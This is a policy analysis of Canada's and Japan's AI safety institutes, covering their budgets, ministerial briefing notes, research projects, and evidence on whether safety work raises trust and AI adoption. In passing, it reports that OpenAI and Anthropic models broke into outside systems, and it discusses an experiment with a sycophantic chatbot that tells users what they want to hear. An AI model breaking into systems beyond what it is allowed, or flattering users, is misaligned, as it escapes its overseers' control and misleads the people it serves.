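The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that already managed much of the national AI strategy, runs one stream. The department pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement to fund projects that researchers propose themselves. According to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, this programme has C$27 million, a little more than half of the institute's first budget. Much of the expertise is at three existing AI institutes: Mila in Montréal, Vector in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

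In the other stream, the government chooses the projects and the National Research Council, its own research organisation, carries them out. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives cybersecurity and national security as examples of the government's priorities. CIFAR also described the C$50 million as "a central tenet of the Bletchley Declaration", which overstates the declaration, since its signatories did not promise to spend anything.

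This design suited a country with famous AI researchers and little money for a new laboratory. The institute could start quickly by paying researchers already in Canada. But the government has less control over the larger stream. If professors propose good projects on bias and few on biological weapons, CIFAR will mostly fund work on bias.

### Two notes for Question Period

In Question Period, members of the Canadian House of Commons can question ministers without notice. The briefing notes for it contain a short answer for the minister to read out and background in case the questions continue. Two notes on the institute, about a year apart, show how the official reason for it changed.

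Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) is dated 25 November, thirteen days after the launch. It gives Champagne a suggested answer to the expected question of how the institute will help mitigate the risks of adopting AI. The answer begins with the "need to ensure the safety of the most powerful AI systems", then covers research, Canadian expertise and work with institutes abroad. The note does not use the word "trust", although Champagne had just based his public case on it.

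The most serious dangers come at the end, under the heading "If pressed on international collaboration". There the minister, Champagne, could say that bad actors might use powerful systems to create disinformation, get past cyber defences or "more easily develop bioweapons", and that it is hard to align increasingly capable systems with the objectives people set for them. Officials therefore seem to have treated catastrophic risk more as the reason for cooperating with allies than as the reason for having an institute at home.

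The background section of the same note describes the fears at Bletchley as misuse in "disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches, and even bioweapon development". The launch release uses nearly the same phrase but replaces bioweapon development with election interference, so the government gave the public the less frightening version.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) was for Evan Solomon, whom Prime Minister Mark Carney had made Canada's first AI minister after the April 2025 election. The expected question is now why the government created the institute. The suggested answer mentions the promise of AI and "questions about risk and safety", then gives the reason: "Ensuring safety is critical to building public trust in AI systems." The note's last line calls public trust essential for adoption and innovation.

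Officials kept the older reasons. The background section now opens with the safety of the most powerful systems, and biological weapons appear further down, in the account of Bletchley. But officials removed the lines on weapons that the minister could read out. They also removed the sentence about the difficulty of aligning AI, though they kept the next one, on how little anyone understands AI's capabilities. Alignment now appears only as a research topic that the institute funds.

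The second note is dated 15 September 2025, but it describes projects that started that November, so someone updated it in November or later. It is therefore evidence of the government's position in late 2025, but it does not show that the change happened in September.

The two notes differ partly because they answer different questions. "How will it reduce risks?" calls for an answer about risks, while "why did you create it?" allows a broader one. The second note also followed the Paris summit of February 2025, where, the officials wrote, governments put more emphasis on adoption and innovation. Champagne had already used the trust argument at the launch, but in 2024 the minister could have defended the institute in Parliament without mentioning it. A year later, trust was the first reason he would give. An older companion note, the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the country's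 AI advantage, had already listed the institute, along with skills training, as something that would help Canadians "reap the full benefits of AI adoption".

### What critics wanted and what the institute funded

Some of the institute's strongest supporters wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks. Duncan Cass-Beggs works on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI* (April 2024), he welcomed the institute as an answer to "severe public safety risks" and asked for a clear mandate and a highly focused research agenda. He also wanted a second body inside the government to turn the research into policy.

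In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) argued that the institute should focus "primarily on the most severe global-scale risks", such as loss of control or the misuse of very advanced systems. They wrote that countries can deal with these risks only together, so a small institute with good foreign partners can contribute. Their economic argument was that Canada is unlikely to produce the next OpenAI, because a next-generation model may cost tens of billions of dollars, but that it could lead in verification, evaluation and AI that is safe by design.

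CIFAR's programme would first examine known and emerging risks, Lowey reported in February 2025, and leave for later the possibility that an AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. Strome, a CIFAR leader, had spoken of larger, "systemic" risks in BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*, but the examples were disinformation and damage to institutions and democracy. This idea of systemic risk is narrower than the one in the EU's AI Act.

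The list of projects in the 2025 note is mixed:

- Through CIFAR, the institute announced ten one-off grants in June 2025, on misinformation, models that are trustworthy and aligned with human values, and the safety of AI in real settings.
- In November 2025 CIFAR started two longer projects. One deals with AI-generated content that gets into the justice system, such as fake evidence. The other tries to reduce bias against dialects, so that models work better for linguistic minorities.
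- The National Research Council stream had begun 13 projects, including work on detecting deepfakes, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and tests for AI models.
- A partnership with the British institute, signed in July 2025 and worth C$1 million, funds research on alignment.
- The institute signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large models, on safety research and testing.

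In the International Network, the institute also co-leads work on synthetic content with Australia, and it contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint multilingual tests of models.

The critics got part of what they wanted. Research on alignment and on autonomous agents is directly relevant to loss of control, and some of the ten grants may be too. But the alignment partnership equals only 2 per cent of the institute's first budget, and neither of the two longer CIFAR projects deals with a catastrophe. The note omits the amounts for most of the projects, so readers can infer little from the number of projects on each topic about how the institute divided its money.

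The trust argument helps to explain the institute's mix of research. If the aim is to make Canadians comfortable with AI, it makes sense to study problems they are likely to meet, such as fake videos, chatbots that misunderstand their dialect or doubtful evidence in court. Hardly anyone avoids using AI at work for fear that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Preventing the worst outcomes would call for roughly the opposite priorities, because many universities and companies already have reasons to study deepfakes and bias. The government never said which aim came first and left the institute to spread C$10 million a year over both.

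CIFAR's choice is defensible, because methods for testing models and making them reliable can serve several ends, and a new programme has to begin with existing researchers and problems. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs complained about priorities but did not ask for the other work to stop. The projects suggest that they were right to worry.

### Trust in the 2026 strategy

In the first half of 2026 the government began to put the trust argument into practice, using the institute to reassure people about immediate worries. In February a teenager who had exchanged disturbing messages with ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had not alerted the police. Minister Solomon asked the institute to examine OpenAI's safety protocols and report back (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026, *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*). In the spring he said that Canada's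 institutions could withstand the threat from Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at breaking cyber defences, citing the institute's capabilities as one reason. The institute had no legal power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Carney presented a new national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. The strategy text, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, calls trust the "north star" and sets out its reasoning more explicitly than any earlier document. It argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it, because people "will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous". It therefore treats safety as a condition for innovation, "not a brake" on it. The government wants the share of businesses that use AI to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034.

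The strategy also contains evidence against this reasoning. The government calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on adoption, citing an international survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. But in a later chapter it cites Statistics Canada's finding that 78 per cent of the firms that do not use AI see no benefit in it for their goods or services. The government concludes, "That is not resistance; it is a translation problem". If this is right, making AI safer will not persuade most of these firms to adopt it, because they need someone to show them how it would be useful. Distrust may still discourage citizens and employees from using AI, but the 60 per cent target measures adoption by businesses.

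It was again unclear whether distrust was a cause or a result of low adoption. When the Prime Minister of Canada announced the strategy, his office wrote that slow adoption "risks undermining public trust", but the strategy itself treats distrust as the cause.

The institute's role is to track emerging risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The evaluations strengthen the argument because a hospital or a bank can read published test results before it buys an AI product, while a grant to a professor reaches the public slowly, if at all. The strategy refers to "clear signals of safety and accountability" and promises a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. The institute has begun to work on the practical problem of how open the evaluations can be. Its website, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence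 Safety Institute*, has a July 2026 article on what information evaluators should share.

In its chapter on protecting Canadians, the government discusses deepfakes, biased decisions, privacy, elections and children's safety. It promises to work with frontier AI companies against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems", but the chapter does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

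The strategy gives the institute C$50 million, which is almost certainly new money and brings its total to C$100 million, although the strategy does not allocate it to particular years. The 2024 budget gave the institute the same amount, and the strategy does include some older money, such as C$30 million for teaching children to code, which the government had already renewed in April. But the strategy says the C$50 million will "expand the capabilities" of the institute, and the original sum was already paying for its existing work. That wording is not conclusive on its own, but press coverage supports the same reading. *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) lists the sum among the top-ups to existing programmes. A Globe and Mail article, which the industry group CFA reposted as *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training,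 adoption and startups* (2026), describes the whole C$2.3 billion as new spending.

However, the institute's share hardly moved, from 2.1 per cent of the AI package in 2024 to about 2.2 per cent of the new spending in 2026. The government gave C$130 million, more than twice the institute's funding, to turning AI research into commercial products (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). Hemmadi and Osman called the increase for safety research "a small boost".

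Helen Hayes of Simon Fraser University agreed that Canadians do not trust AI but objected that the government treated this as a lack of knowledge. "Literacy is not a substitute for safety", she said, because a course on how AI works does not show that anyone has tested a product for harm or supervises it. The strategy proposed no new AI regulation beyond the privacy and online-safety laws that the government had long promised. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a policy group, thought the government was taking it on faith that adoption would lead to productivity and prosperity. Hayes's objection is more serious for Canada's AI safety institute, whose evaluations are among the few parts of the strategy that could address it.

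### The turn to frontier risks in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Canadian ministers began to talk about AI safety differently. Solomon called a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, and Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models three days later. On 22 September Solomon said he had discussed with his G7 counterparts setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

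Solomon then went to London, where Canada and Britain renewed their institutes' May 2024 partnership. They announced the renewal on 13 October in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two governments promised to focus more on sharing information about "frontier AI risks and capabilities". They will hold regular exchanges on new risks and ways of testing models, and work on common security standards. They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

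The statement does not mention public trust and refers to adoption only in passing. This may partly reflect British influence, since a joint text has to suit both sides and Britain had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute. The governments agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They did not specify which frontier risks they meant or announce any funding.

Still, the partnership is close to what Cass-Beggs asked for in April 2024, which was for the institute to work with its counterparts abroad and have a direct line to national security officials. It also gives the institute work that the trust argument cannot justify. Warnings sent through intelligence channels can protect Canadians, but the public will never read them, so they cannot make people more willing to use AI.

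## Whether government safety work raises trust, and trust raises AI use

The trust argument in Canada's strategy combines three claims: that public safety work raises trust in AI, that trust raises use, and that use raises productivity. Each claim needs its own evidence. Singapore and France have also appealed to trust.

Researchers could test the first claim by telling a random half of a group that a public institute had tested a product, then comparing how far the two halves trusted it. They could test the second by raising some firms' trust in an AI product without changing the product, then checking whether those firms used more AI. They could test the third by giving AI to some of a set of similar firms and comparing productivity a few years later. In each test, finding no difference between the groups would count against the claim. The available evidence is less direct. The closest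 experiments on the first claim study labels and certificates, so they show only by analogy what a safety institute might do for trust.

### Experiments with labels and certificates

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest any part of it. Some got a human adviser and the rest a software one. Of those with software, one group learned nothing about its quality. Another learned that TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know from car inspections, had certified it. A third learned that a mathematical proof had confirmed that it worked correctly.

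Average trust, on a five-point scale, was 3.16 for the software without assurance, 3.06 for the certified version and 3.04 for the proven one. The type of assurance accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in trust. Participants handed slightly more money to the certified adviser (about €54,500 on average, against €51,700 with no assurance), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

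This result is evidence against the idea that certificates reassure people, though the experiment may have understated their effect. The money was imaginary, and the description of the certified adviser warned that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", which may have cancelled the effect of the certificate. A careful public institute would probably attach similar caveats to its own findings.

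Other studies found that labels do raise trust. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) combines 12 interviews with a representative survey of 302 people, in which labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three more studies with the same basic result, but in these studies labels also lowered people's trust in unlabelled AI products and their intention to use them. Some of the gain for labelled products may therefore come from a loss for unlabelled ones. A government that wants more AI use overall would have to subtract that loss, which could be large if few products qualify for a label.

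The results may conflict partly because a label's effect depends on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal. In *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment with 757 people on the security badges that websites display, participants who were sceptical of the badges became more mistrustful of the company and felt less protected.

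### What people tell surveys about assurance

The Canadian strategy takes its figures on trust from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study that the consulting group KPMG helped to fund. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each country had at least 1,001 respondents, and with a few exceptions the researchers matched them to the population by age, gender and region.

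Eighty-three per cent of respondents said safeguards such as monitoring, human oversight and clear accountability would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party, the safeguard closest to an institute's work, had the lowest figure of the eight listed, at 74 per cent. The right to keep one's data out of the system had the highest, at 86 per cent. However, agreeing with such a statement commits respondents to nothing, and the German participants who were shown a certificate did not trust the software more as a result.

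Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor combined the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate with the belief that governments, companies and other organisations will use AI in the public interest. Its weight in the model was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits from AI and −0.08 for worrying about its risks. This is the best survey evidence for the governments' case, but the researchers write that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from their data. Someone who likes AI will tend to think it well regulated, and confidence that technology companies will use AI well is close to trust in AI itself.

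Safety work can also reassure only people who have heard of it, and 83 per cent of respondents did not know of any AI law, regulation or policy in their country. The EU's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, yet people in the EU were no more aware of AI rules than people in other advanced economies, and no more satisfied with them. The researchers attribute this to timing, because the Act's first obligations applied only from February 2025. That explanation is reasonable, but an institute that publishes technical reports is likely to attract less attention than a law that applies across the EU.

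If trust in a label depends on trust in its issuer, governments are at a disadvantage. In advanced economies, 58 per cent of respondents had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 78 per cent for universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations. Canada and Singapore, which rely on universities for much of their institutes' work, may therefore find it easier to earn trust than a country whose ministry does the testing. This is a guess, because the question was about developing and using AI, not checking it.

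The same team had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, which allows a crude before-and-after comparison. In Britain, where a safety institute had existed for about a year by the second survey, willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.1 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. In Japan, whose institute was then nine months old, it fell from 4.0 to 3.3. But it also fell in Brazil, which had no institute, from 5.0 to 4.4, so the figures do not show that the institutes failed. They suggest that any reassurance the institutes provided was small compared with the other influences on people's attitudes.

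### Whether trust leads to use

Trust in AI and use of it rise together across countries. In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people trust AI and 80 per cent use it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 per cent in advanced economies. Canada scored 3.6 out of 7 for trust, ranking 42nd of 47. It is less unusual than its rank suggests, since Australia, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and New Zealand had the same score to one decimal place, and France, Germany, Japan and Finland scored lower.

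A correlation between countries does not show that trust causes use. People in emerging economies are also more likely to have had some training in AI (50 per cent against 32), and training could raise both trust and use. Using AI could also raise trust. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or deliberately change their trust. The German experiment does not settle the matter either. Participants who trusted their adviser more invested more, but they answered the trust questions after choosing the amount and may have adjusted their answers to fit the choice.

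Official figures on business use of AI are a poor fit for the argument that trust raises AI use. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives Eurostat's figures for the EU countries where the most and the fewest firms use AI. The table shows them alongside the trust scores.

| Country | Public trust in AI, out of 7 (Gillespie and colleagues) | Firms using AI in 2025 (Cyprus Mail) |
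|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.8 | 42.0% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 37.8% |
| Sweden | 3.7 | 35.0% |
| Poland | 3.8 | 8.4% |
| Romania | 4.1 | 5.2% |

Finland has the lowest trust score of all 47 countries, but its firms are seven times as likely to use AI as Romania's, so low public trust need not keep business use low. The table shows only the extremes, and as in any comparison between countries, other differences may matter. Finland is richer than Romania, and the managers who buy software may not share the public's level of trust. Germany also had a low trust score, 3.5, and 37 per cent of its firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*.

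In the Canadian strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada puts AI use among small and medium-sized firms at about 8 per cent in Canada, 26 per cent in Germany and 18 per cent in France. Neither Germany nor France scores higher than Canada on trust, yet the ministry names low trust as one of the two constraints that hold Canada back.

AI use in Canada has also grown without a rise in trust. Between 2022 and 2024, Canadians' willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.6, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 34 to 58 per cent. Use has kept growing since. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to spring 2026, up from 12.2 per cent a year earlier and 6.1 per cent the year before that. Canadian HR Reporter's *How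 many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* reports that 35.9 per cent of workers used generative AI on the job in the year to March 2026. Many Canadians remained wary of the technology. In polling cited in the June 2026 strategy, 34 per cent thought AI good for society, 36 per cent thought it harmful, and half saw it as a threat to humanity.

So people can use AI without first trusting it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people use it because it helps them, despite their doubts about its wider effects. Some also feel they have little choice. Half of the employees surveyed expected to be left behind if they did not use it. Use might still have grown faster if people had trusted AI more.

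### Why firms say they do not use AI

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) is the most useful source on firms' own reasons for not planning to use AI. In the summer of 2025, two-thirds of firms had no plans to use AI in the following year, and Statistics Canada asked them why.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of firms with no plans |
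|---|---|
| Not relevant to the firm's goods or services | 78.1% |
| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 11.3% |
| Concerns about privacy or security | 8.1% |
| AI not yet mature enough | 7.6% |
| Too expensive | 4.7% |
| Concerns about bias | 3.2% |
| Laws and regulations | 2.2% |

Privacy or security, immaturity and bias are the reasons closest to distrust. Firms could give more than one reason, so together these apply to at most 19 per cent of these firms. Some managers may have answered "not relevant" because they had never looked into AI, and distrust may be why they hadn't. The survey neither rules this out nor supports it.

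The 2026 survey gives more support to the trust argument. Statistics Canada found that concern about cybersecurity or privacy was the most common barrier, reported by 13.4 per cent of businesses, ahead of cost at 10.6 per cent. The share was 26.4 per cent in health care and social assistance, 30.0 per cent among firms with 100 or more employees, and 30.9 per cent in information and cultural industries, which use AI more than any other sector. These worries seem to be most common among firms that have looked closely at AI, and many of those firms still use it.

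Hospitals and large companies worry about whether an AI product will keep their data safe, which can be tested, and they have staff who can understand a technical evaluation. An institute that published such tests might well persuade some of them to use AI.

About seven in ten EU firms that considered using AI and decided against it cited a lack of expertise. Legal uncertainty and data protection were also among the four most common reasons. According to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, the firms that decided against AI make up only 11.1 per cent of EU firms, and Eurostat asks about barriers only if a firm has considered using AI. Euronews reported that among firms with 50 to 249 employees, Danish, German and Finnish ones were the most likely to say they lacked expertise, although Denmark and Finland lead the EU in AI use. Governments could reduce legal uncertainty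 by explaining the rules clearly, which might raise use without changing how much anyone trusts AI.

### Whether use raises productivity

The evidence for the third claim is mixed. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarises a study by Li and Liu. Li works at the ministry that houses the Canadian institute. Firms that used AI had 16.8 per cent higher labour productivity than comparable firms that did not. Part of this lead existed before the firms adopted AI, and the lead fell to 10.2 per cent once Li and Liu allowed for that. When they also allowed for research spending, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and staff training, it fell to 5.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They also found no significant link between adopting AI and short-term growth in productivity.

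The data come from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so they may understate what current models can do, and gains from a new technology often take years to appear. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that adoption alone will add the nearly C$200 billion to GDP that Canada hopes for in its strategy. The productive firms had good data and trained staff as well as AI, so a firm that buys only the AI may gain little.

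### Raising trust and deserving it

More trust in AI is better only when the product is trustworthy, though governments usually write as if it were always better. Many employees in the Melbourne survey should, if anything, trust AI less, since two in three said they relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI.

A good safety test can lower trust by revealing a real fault. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. People who saw a label disclosing this fault rated the chatbot's moral trustworthiness 0.18 standard deviations lower than people who saw no label, and their trust in its performance was 0.11 standard deviations lower. They were also less inclined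 to use it again. These effects were small, but lower trust was appropriate because the chatbot did have the fault. A label identifying the system only as AI made no measurable difference.

However, the labels had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. Publishing a fault may therefore not protect users unless the company also fixes it.

When a government funds an institute to raise trust, officials who have to show that trust is rising have a reason to publicise the products that pass and say little about those that fail. A better goal would be for people to trust good products more and bad ones less. An institute could achieve that while average trust fell, which would slow adoption by the Canadian strategy's reasoning.

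### The argument from accidents

Preventing accidents is a better argument for safety institutes than reassuring the public. A serious accident could turn people and firms against AI, so preventing one would protect adoption even if labels didn't work and hardly anyone had heard of the institute that helped or followed its research.

The second half of the German experiment offers some support. Tausch and colleagues told half of their participants that the adviser had gained 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large gap, although the participants also read that market conditions had played a part. A bad outcome thus affected trust far more than a certificate did.

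But the financial loss was imaginary, and the participants judged only the adviser that caused it. The accident argument holds only if people also turn away from other AI products, including ones with a good record. *Beyond Black Boxes* found that a label on one product changes how people see others, which makes such a spillover plausible, but the effect of a label is weak evidence for the effect of a disaster.

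In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. These disclosures could test the argument that accidents slow AI adoption. Statistics Canada finished collecting its latest figures on 6 May, before the disclosures, and plans to publish new statistics on business use of AI from 2027. If growth in use stalls, the argument will look stronger, though a weak economy could also cause a stall.

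To prevent an accident that would discourage a whole country from using AI, an institute should concentrate on the most severe dangers. It also needs companies to act on its findings, but the Canadian institute cannot force them to.

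## Japan's case for guidance to companies and shared terms with partners

Japan's AI Safety Institute has no power over companies either, but the government first justified it by pointing to what other countries were doing rather than to public trust. In December 2023 the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to create the institute, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it the same month to the AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts. "International awareness of AI safety has been growing," he said, so Japan needed an organisation to research evaluation methods and create standards. According to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, the government also thought the institute might help develop risk-assessment software and accredit AI companies.

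The institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a state agency. METI, the economy ministry, gave "the growing international interests about the AI safety" as the official reason. The institute's provisional tasks were to study standards and methods for evaluating safety and to work with similar institutes abroad; they no longer included accreditation. The launch text contains no mention of specific harms, or even general ones such as bias or misuse. The only hint that officials had security in mind is that the participating bodies include the National Police Agency and the Ministry of Defense.

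International interest in AI safety gave Japan a practical motive to create its institute, though it was not evidence that AI is dangerous. Britain and the United States were starting to settle how to test AI, and Japan, which had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, had a reputation in the field to maintain. The government kept to this explanation. In briefing slides from July 2025, the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025) again traced the institute to the growing international importance of AI governance and to the British summit.

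### An adviser for voluntary rules

In June 2024 AISI Japan described its purpose as supporting "public and private sector efforts". It said that everyone who develops or uses AI should understand the risks and manage them for as long as a system is in use, and that the institute should help them do this while promoting innovation.

Companies are meant to follow the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and the communications ministry published in April 2024 by merging older guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary and cover developers, providers and business users of AI. The institute helps run the study group that updates them. The ministries issued new versions in November 2024, March 2025 and March 2026, and it would be hard to update legislation that often.

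A body without powers suited this system. The government could open it two months after announcing it, because it needed no new law. The government also did not have to take powers away from any ministry, which would have been difficult with ten ministries and agencies involved. Companies may also be more willing to discuss their weaknesses with an adviser than with an inspector. But Japan had not firmly decided against binding rules. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* reports that the ruling party began to consider AI legislation in early 2024, as the institute was opening. An institute that wrote standards would have been useful whether or not Japan adopted binding rules.

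CSIS also separates the risks of artificial general intelligence from "real social risks", where people use a technology in ways that conflict with norms such as safety and human rights. The institute's definition of AI safety mostly concerns the social risks. It covers safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, with the aim of reducing "societal risks", which may be physical, psychological or economic. A catastrophe would count as a physical risk, but the definition does not single it out.

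The shared structure had drawbacks. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), the institute described itself as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information, with several layers of governance that made it hard to move quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay made it hard to recruit AI specialists. The institute had about 30 people, including part-timers, in January 2025 and about 30 in March 2026. Over the same period the ministries of health, agriculture and transport joined, so a team of about the same size answered to more ministries.

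### What a company saves with a crosswalk

The institute's clearest contribution to interoperability is a crosswalk, which matches the terms and requirements of one framework to those of another. It links the Japanese guidelines to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on finding, measuring and managing AI risks. The institute published the first part on 30 April 2024, eleven days after the guidelines came out, and the second that September. Work on the crosswalk began in January 2024, before the institute existed, which suggests that shared terms were an aim from the start, not a later justification.

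Suppose a Japanese company has trained a model to read medical forms and wants to sell it to an American hospital group. The Japanese guidelines ask developers to verify that their training data contain no personal data, confidential information, or material protected by copyright or other rights. The NIST framework instead has one item asking organisations to examine and document privacy risks, and another for the risk of infringing someone else's intellectual property. By comparing the two frameworks, the company can see that its single check of the data provides evidence for both American items. It can also see what is missing, such as a written record of how it did the check.

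The company does not have to do a second analysis starting from the American framework. Both frameworks are voluntary and neither government licenses products under them, so there is no approval process for it to skip. The hospital group can still demand its own audit. The saving is therefore probably modest, and neither of the institute's two annual reports estimates it in hours or yen.

The crosswalk is more useful because NIST had already matched its framework to others. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) present the American framework as a route to other countries' guidelines, including Singapore's AI Verify, and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company could go from the Japanese terms to the American ones, then to the Singaporean ones. But each match is approximate, so after two steps the first and last terms may differ in a way that matters.

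Translation can also lead countries to read the same terms differently. To prevent this, the institute checked a Japanese translation of the NIST framework with the US government, including the Commerce and State departments, before publishing it in July 2024.

This approach makes Japan dependent on the United States. If NIST rewrites its framework, the Japanese institute has to match Japan's guidance to the new version. In June 2025 the US government renamed its own AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to competitiveness and national security.

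### The guide to evaluation

In September 2024 the institute published its Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety for companies that develop or provide AI systems. The guide gives examples of risks and of what to test for, suggests who should test and when, and summarises testing methods. Its ten headings are harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness and inclusion, high-risk and unintended uses, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality, and verifiability. In March 2025 the institute added material on multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text.

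An ordinary company could cause most of these problems with an ordinary product. A bank could use the guide to check whether its chatbot reveals customers' details or treats some customers unfairly. Instructions for making a weapon would count as harmful output, but none of the guide's headings covers people losing control of an AI system.

Companies found the guide hard to apply because turning its general advice into specific questions and data sets took specialist knowledge and trial and error, as the institute acknowledged in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). In September 2025 it therefore released a free, open-source testing tool with data sets, and about ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements. The institute wrote that it had developed the tool, but the Cabinet Office (内閣府), describing what is probably the same tool, said the institute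 had paid NEC and other companies to build it and then released it under its own name.

### The AI law and the arrival of the trust argument

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the law on its page *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* ("Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology"): Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the risks. The law is meant to promote innovation while dealing with those risks. It allows the government to investigate, guide and advise companies, but not to punish them.

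The law also required a national plan for AI, and the Cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025. In the plan, the Cabinet Office (2026) tied AI to industrial competitiveness and national security and warned that Japan "cannot afford to fall behind". In the draft, the government also gave a new reason for the institute, writing that it was "crucial to dispel the public's concerns", and said the institute should "immediately" grow to about twice its size, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

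This is close to Canada's trust argument. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, a legal analysis, describes the institute as part of an "adoption-first approach" that builds trust through technical assurance. In July 2026 slides, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) claimed that guidelines and test results from experts in a field lead to "greater social acceptance of AI". It cited no evidence for this claim, which the experiments with labels and certificates support only in part. It will also be hard to tell whether the reassurance works. Some participants in an expert panel asked for numerical targets, including one for the share of citizens who use AI, but the government decided it was too early to set them.

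### The plan for 200 staff

On 19 December 2025, Takaichi ordered that the institute be strengthened, aiming for 200 staff, the size of the British institute and a much higher goal than doubling. The official minutes from the Artificial Intelligence Strategy Headquarters (人工知能戦略本部) (2025), the group of ministers that she chairs, confirm the figure and give her reason as growing anxiety about AI's safety. She told two ministers to bring in people from every ministry, industry and universities. This was her second instruction, after one to get more than 100,000 officials using a government AI tool. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* quotes her telling the same meeting that "AI will dictate our national power".

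Her party, the Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党), published its own demands that day in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) ("Urgent Proposal on Strengthening the AI Safety Institute"). In it, a party subcommittee also took Britain as the benchmark but asked for 60 people as a first step. It wanted the world's AI developers to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before release. To make that possible, it proposed salaries above civil-service rates, stable funding and staff on loan from every ministry.

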